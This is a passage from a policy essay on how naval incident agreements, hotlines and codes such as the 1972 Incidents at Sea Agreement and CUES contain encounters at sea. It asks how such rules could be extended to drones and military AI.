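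Armed forces already use language models for planning. Elbaum and Panter wrote in 2025 that American national-security agencies had begun to use versions of commercial models, and that tools were being built to help senior officials plan for scenarios and develop courses of action. Erskine and Miller describe agreements in late 2024 that gave American defence agencies access to models from Anthropic and Meta. Defense Llama, a product built on Meta's model, is marketed for planning operations and understanding an adversary's weaknesses. In China, researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used DeepSeek's model to generate military simulations, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025).

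Some commanders and politicians consult chatbots themselves. Major General William Taylor, who led the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters in October 2025 that he was using one to improve his decision-making. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, though his office said he did not give them sensitive information. There is no public evidence that a government has let a model choose its response to a deadly incident. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen and colleagues note.

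A model is more likely to shape the response lower in the chain of command, when a staff officer asks it for three options an hour before a meeting. If all three involve force, the leader may never hear about an option that doesn't. Staffs could reduce this risk by writing down their own options before consulting the model. Comparing the two lists over many exercises would also show whether the model was making the staff more or less inclined to strike.

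## How agreements and hotlines contain an incident

After a deadly encounter, a government has to judge whether the other side acted deliberately. Agreements on conduct at sea and in the air give it a standard for judging, and it can use a hotline to ask the other side what happened. The agreements may also prevent some incidents. But most were written for crewed warships and aircraft, while coastguards, militias and drones now account for many of the incidents.

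### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews often aimed weapons at each other, flew low over each other's decks and steered their ships at each other to force the other side to turn away. Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard the plane. The United States had proposed talks earlier that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The American navy secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

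Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes the terms of the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement. Ships must keep well clear of each other and must not hinder the other side's formations. Crews must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at those ships' bridges. Raynova (2016), in *Main elements of the relevant agreements*, quotes the rule that ships spying on others must avoid "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance". A summary by the Federation of American Scientists adds that each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol also banned simulated attacks on non-military ships.

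The agreement sets no minimum distance. Soviet negotiators asked for one and the Americans refused, so each captain has to judge what "well clear" means.

Much of the agreement's value may lie in what happens after an incident. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) tells captains to report a possible violation promptly and to send a detailed account within 15 working days, with a chronology, a chart of the ships' movements and preferably video. The Navy can raise the case with the Russian naval attaché almost at once, without making a diplomatic protest. Officers from both navies then review the cases at an annual meeting.

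They did this in private. According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the American files carried the stamp "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". At one meeting in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished, which he could hardly have done in public.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He took the figures from an article by a retired admiral, and they come without a definition of an incident. If incidents are independent, chance would usually move a yearly count of 100 by only about 10, so a fall of 60 needs another explanation.

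The agreement may explain the drop in incidents, but so may détente. The two governments signed the agreement at a summit where they also agreed to limit nuclear missiles, and the improved relations may have led to calmer orders for their captains. Pedrozo thinks it also mattered that the Soviet Union was building an ocean-going navy, which gave it the same interest as the United States in free movement at sea. A change in reporting is a less likely explanation, because the agreement gave crews a new reason to report incidents, which should have raised the count.

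The years after 1979 help separate these explanations, because détente ended when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Winkler (2022) reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that in April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the *Harlan County*, a landing ship watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed that month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that it was the proper place to complain about violations. The American delegation went to Moscow in May.

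In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He gave no figures and was praising his own navy's agreement, but he belonged to an administration with little reason to flatter the Soviets. Détente had ended by then, so if it had been the only cause of the decline, incidents should have returned to their old level.

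The agreement probably reduced incidents, though nobody can say by how much. Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s, as CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) notes.

### The codes of 2014

In April 2014, 21 navies meeting in Qingdao, China, endorsed the Western Pacific Naval Symposium's *Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* (2014), usually called CUES. It gives crews radio channels, standard phrases and signals for meeting a foreign warship unexpectedly. It also lists actions that "the prudent commander might generally avoid", including aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radar at others. The code is "not legally binding" and does not require a crew to tell the other ship where it is going. The symposium does not settle disputes about the code.

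The United States and China added their own rules that November. The preamble to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) refers to the collision regulations, CUES and the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries hold regular safety talks. An annex covers encounters between ships, and a 2015 supplement from the Department of Defense added rules for aircraft.

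The rules for aircraft allow broad exceptions. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) quotes a clause under which crews should follow them "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". A pilot whose mission is to drive a surveillance aircraft away could claim that exception every time. Under the annex, aircrew should also avoid uncivil language and unfriendly gestures.

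| | US-Soviet agreement, 1972 | CUES, 2014 | US-China rules, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Yes | No | No |
| Coastguards | American ones only | No | No |
| Uncrewed craft | Defines aircraft as "manned" | Naval drones in the air | No specific rules |
| Regular review of incidents | Yearly, between navies | No | Yearly, between militaries |

The latest consultative meeting took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) called the exchange "candid, pragmatic and constructive". The two sides reviewed how each had applied the 2014 rules over the year and discussed topics for 2027. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers had also met in Hawaii in May and a separate working group on crisis communication met in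 Washington on 2 and 3 November. Neither Chinese account mentions coastguards or uncrewed vehicles, or gives a count of incidents.

The meetings are a good sign in themselves, but they have achieved less than the American-Soviet ones. The U.S. Naval Institute article gives several reasons. The two countries disagree about what a foreign navy may do within 200 nautical miles of China's coast. Each now tends to publish film of the other's misconduct, after which admirals are unlikely to admit a mistake. Warner and Gorshkov also signed in 1972 on behalf of their national leaders, whereas only the defence ministries back the Chinese-American arrangements.

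The article also quotes Samuel Paparo, an American admiral who believed Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. If he was right, a safety meeting could do little about it, because officers can correct a pilot who disobeys the rules but not one who is doing what his government wants.

### Why coastguards and militias fall outside

On 8 March 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an unarmed American surveillance ship, in the South China Sea. One was a navy ship, two belonged to civilian agencies and two were cargo ships. By Pedrozo's account, the cargo ships tried to snag the *Impeccable*'s sonar cable and then stopped in front of the American ship, forcing it to make an emergency stop. An agreement between the two navies would have covered only one of the Chinese vessels, the navy ship, which took no direct part.

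The formal reason for such gaps is that navies negotiated the codes and cannot make promises for another ministry's ships. *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* points out that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement vessels and aircraft. The formal reason has been weaker for China since 2018, when its coastguard became part of an armed police force under the same commission that commands the navy.

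Sovereignty is a bigger obstacle. A coastguard exists to stop, board and turn away ships in waters its government claims. If China agreed to keep its cutters clear of Philippine boats at a disputed shoal, it would come close to admitting that the boats had a right to be there. Militias make agreement even harder, because a government can hardly accept rules for fishing boats it denies directing. Presidents Obama and Xi promised in 2015 to work on rules for coastguards, but six years later none had appeared.

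The water-cannon incident of 5 December 2026, two weeks after the Shanghai meeting, shows how much existing agreements leave uncovered. Both ships belonged to coastguards, and the Philippines takes no part in the Chinese-American talks.

### Unanswered hotlines

Governments set up hotlines to explain an incident before the other side reacts. In Asia these lines have often failed at that moment. After the EP-3 collision in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. That August, Philippine diplomats tried for several hours to reach Beijing on a maritime hotline while Chinese ships were firing water cannon at a supply mission. China and the Philippines agreed on new lines of communication in July 2024.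 *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) found that hotlines set up in 2016 between China and its South-East Asian neighbours had reportedly played no major part in the many incidents since.

CNAS suggests that China treats military contact as a reward for good behaviour, whereas the United States regards it as most useful when relations are worst. China has often broken off contacts over American dealings with Taiwan. In August 2022 it cancelled several sets of talks, including those on maritime safety, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The United States has also used meetings to show displeasure. In 1985 it delayed the yearly review with the Soviet navy by six months after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany.

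The other likely reason is that a Chinese officer who answers the phone has no authority to say anything before knowing the Communist Party's position, and the Party may not have one in the first hours. Silence may then mean only that the leaders are still deciding, but a nervous government could take it as preparation for an attack.

A hotline is also too slow for the encounter itself. A crew with six minutes to identify an aircraft cannot wait while two ministries find an interpreter so they can talk. A call may still affect the decision to retaliate, which governments make over hours or days, if the caller knows what happened. The Philippine government took days to settle on an account of the June 2024 clash, so a prompt call might have conveyed the wrong explanation.

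### Seat belts for speeding drivers

Chinese officials' more basic objection is that safety rules make unwelcome patrols less risky and so encourage more of them. American officials recall Chinese counterparts comparing such rules to seat belts for speeding drivers. In June 2023 the defence minister, Li Shangfu, responded to a question about close encounters by saying that foreign warships and aircraft should stay away from China's waters and airspace.

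The United States replies that the patrols are lawful and will continue with or without rules, so refusing rules only makes them deadlier. American surveillance flights resumed within weeks of the EP-3 collision in 2001, which supports the claim that patrols will continue. Austin also argued that defence chiefs should talk at any time, not only when relations are good.

The seat-belt effect is real in principle. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving less carefully, though later studies mostly found a much smaller effect. If rules cut the danger of each encounter at sea by 60 per cent, it would take two and a half times as many encounters to cancel the gain. This does not appear to have happened between the Americans and Soviets in the 1970s, because the fall from 100 to 40 was in total incidents, including any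 from extra patrols that the agreement encouraged.

That answers the objection only if China is mainly worried about accidents. If China wants the patrols to end, fewer accidents do not make up for more American ships.

Incidents agreements have also met objections on the American side. Pedrozo, a former legal adviser to American forces in the Pacific, opposed one with China partly because he expected Beijing to demand fixed stand-off distances and then use them to push American surveillance away from China's coast. He also thought an agreement would give undue status to a navy much weaker than the American one. That second argument is weaker now that China's navy has more ships than America's.

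### What would have to change for machines

The existing codes assume that someone aboard is keeping watch, listening to the radio and afraid of a collision. Navies could agree on how uncrewed craft should behave even though lawyers have not settled which of them count as vessels.

**Identification.** CNAS recommends standard signals and communications for uncrewed craft, and asks whether the signals could also show how autonomous a craft is. That would be harder because autonomy is mostly software. A remotely controlled boat can look exactly like one that steers itself, and its owner could change the setting during a voyage. A light meaning "nobody aboard" would be simpler, and more useful to a captain wondering whether a shot would kill people. But a rival could also use the light to identify craft it could seize at little risk.

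**Behaviour near crewed ships.** Both the 1972 agreement and CUES discourage crews from aiming weapons. An exploding drone is itself the weapon, so a straight course towards a ship is equivalent to aiming a gun at it. A rule for drones would have to limit their course and speed near crewed ships.

Under CUES, captains are meant to judge a safe distance based on visibility, traffic, the sea, the reliability of their engines and what they understand of the other ship's intentions. A machine would need a specific distance, and the right one depends on speed. To leave a crew three minutes to react, a 5-knot sea drone would have to stay a quarter of a nautical mile away, a 40-knot boat 2 miles, and a drone flying at 50 metres a second nearly 5 miles. Britain and Russia revised their agreement in 2021 to adjust safe distances for modern weapons, as Anthony and colleagues note, so such agreements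 can be updated.

But a state can also use a distance rule to apply pressure. If every uncrewed boat had to stay 2 miles from a coastguard ship, a ship that stopped in a channel would close off a circle 4 miles wide to them. Negotiators could reduce this problem by letting a slow uncrewed boat pass closer on a steady course that does not point at the ship.

The 1972 rule requiring three to five days' notice would suit trials and exercises with swarms. Navies are unlikely to announce surveillance patrols, because the notice would help a rival intercept them. Warnings must also reach the people at risk. In 2020 American fishing boats in the Bering Sea ran into a large Russian naval exercise. The US Coast Guard had known about the exercise but had no means of telling the boats in time.

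Under CUES, a disabled ship signals that it cannot steer by giving at least six short blasts on its whistle and showing two black balls by day or two red lights at night. CNAS wants a similar signal for uncrewed craft whose operators have lost control. The craft could send it automatically when its link fails. A signal sent before anybody is hurt would be more convincing than an excuse afterwards.

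The government in the earlier example puts the chance that a killing was deliberate at 30 per cent. If faulty craft send the signal 80 per cent of the time and attackers only 10 per cent, a signal sent before the killing lowers that estimate to about 5 per cent. If attackers learn to fake the signal 60 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to 24 per cent. These percentages are invented. States could discourage faking by agreeing that anyone may tow away or sink an uncrewed craft that shows the signal and keeps approaching.

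The two sides would also need to know whom to call about an incident involving a drone, because the admiral whose fleet is nearest may have no control over it. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* warns that remote operators may be outside the region and less familiar with the orders that apply there.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

*AI and International Stability*, a 2021 CNAS paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes an international agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave in peacetime and give armed forces a channel for discussing what went wrong. The rules should be clear and, as far as possible, self-enforcing, so that a side that broke them would hurt itself. Rules about which ship gives way work like this, because a ship that ignores them may sink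 in a collision.

The 2024 CNAS report proposes a more gradual approach, first extending the Chinese-American arrangements to uncrewed craft and then seeking changes to multilateral rules. It also suggests zones closed to armed uncrewed craft and a promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. It allows five to fifteen years for all this, and proposes that the United States adopt some of the rules alone if China refuses. Adopting them alone would have some value, because an American drone that always identified itself and reported its own faults would be easier to understand, whatever China's drones did.

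An agreement that limits conduct is less vulnerable to the usual objection, that compliance can't be verified, than one that limits autonomy itself. Limits on autonomy would be unworkable because no state will let a rival inspect its weapons' software for weaknesses, and an update could change the software the next day. Conduct can be observed from outside. The officers who met under the 1972 agreement did not need to know why a ship had turned, because they had film of it turning. A rule that a drone must stay 2 miles from a warship applies whether a person or a program steered it closer, and its owner is answerable either way. Both navies would still need to keep their own radar records, since film and position signals can be faked.

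The objection about incentives is stronger. CNAS itself concludes that successful agreements of this kind are rare and cannot stop a state that wants to break them. It doubts that one would have saved the MQ-9 that a Russian fighter hit over the Black Sea in 2023. A violation can even make things worse if the other side treats it as grounds for retaliation. A government that finds it useful to blame a drone's software also has little reason to define what counts as a fault.

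The border agreements between India and China are a more encouraging precedent. They did not prevent the deadly fighting of 2020, but CNAS thinks they may be why the soldiers used fists and clubs instead of firearms. China and the United States also share an interest in avoiding a war that neither has chosen. That may be enough for an agreement on fault signals, which would require little of either side, but probably not for one on distances, where each side expects the other to gain.

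### Wider talks on military AI

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They pledge to test their systems, train users to recognise automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A navy that did this should have fewer errors with its guns and drones. But the declaration is not binding, neither China nor Russia has endorsed it, and it has no rules for how two ships should act when they meet.

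The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement does not cover patrol boats or intelligence reports, though it might matter if an incident grew into a nuclear crisis. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Global Times. Its report mentions crisis communication but not military AI.

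Two days later, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that experts have two years to produce a text. The governments did not decide whether it would be binding. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States had wanted a slower process leading to a non-binding agreement.

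Even strict rules on autonomous weapons would cover only part of the problem. They could limit which targets a ship's gun may fire at without a person's approval, which might prevent some mistaken killings. They would probably not apply to software that labels contacts, chatbots that write intelligence reports, or unarmed surveillance drones, which could still cut across a destroyer's bow without breaking the rules.
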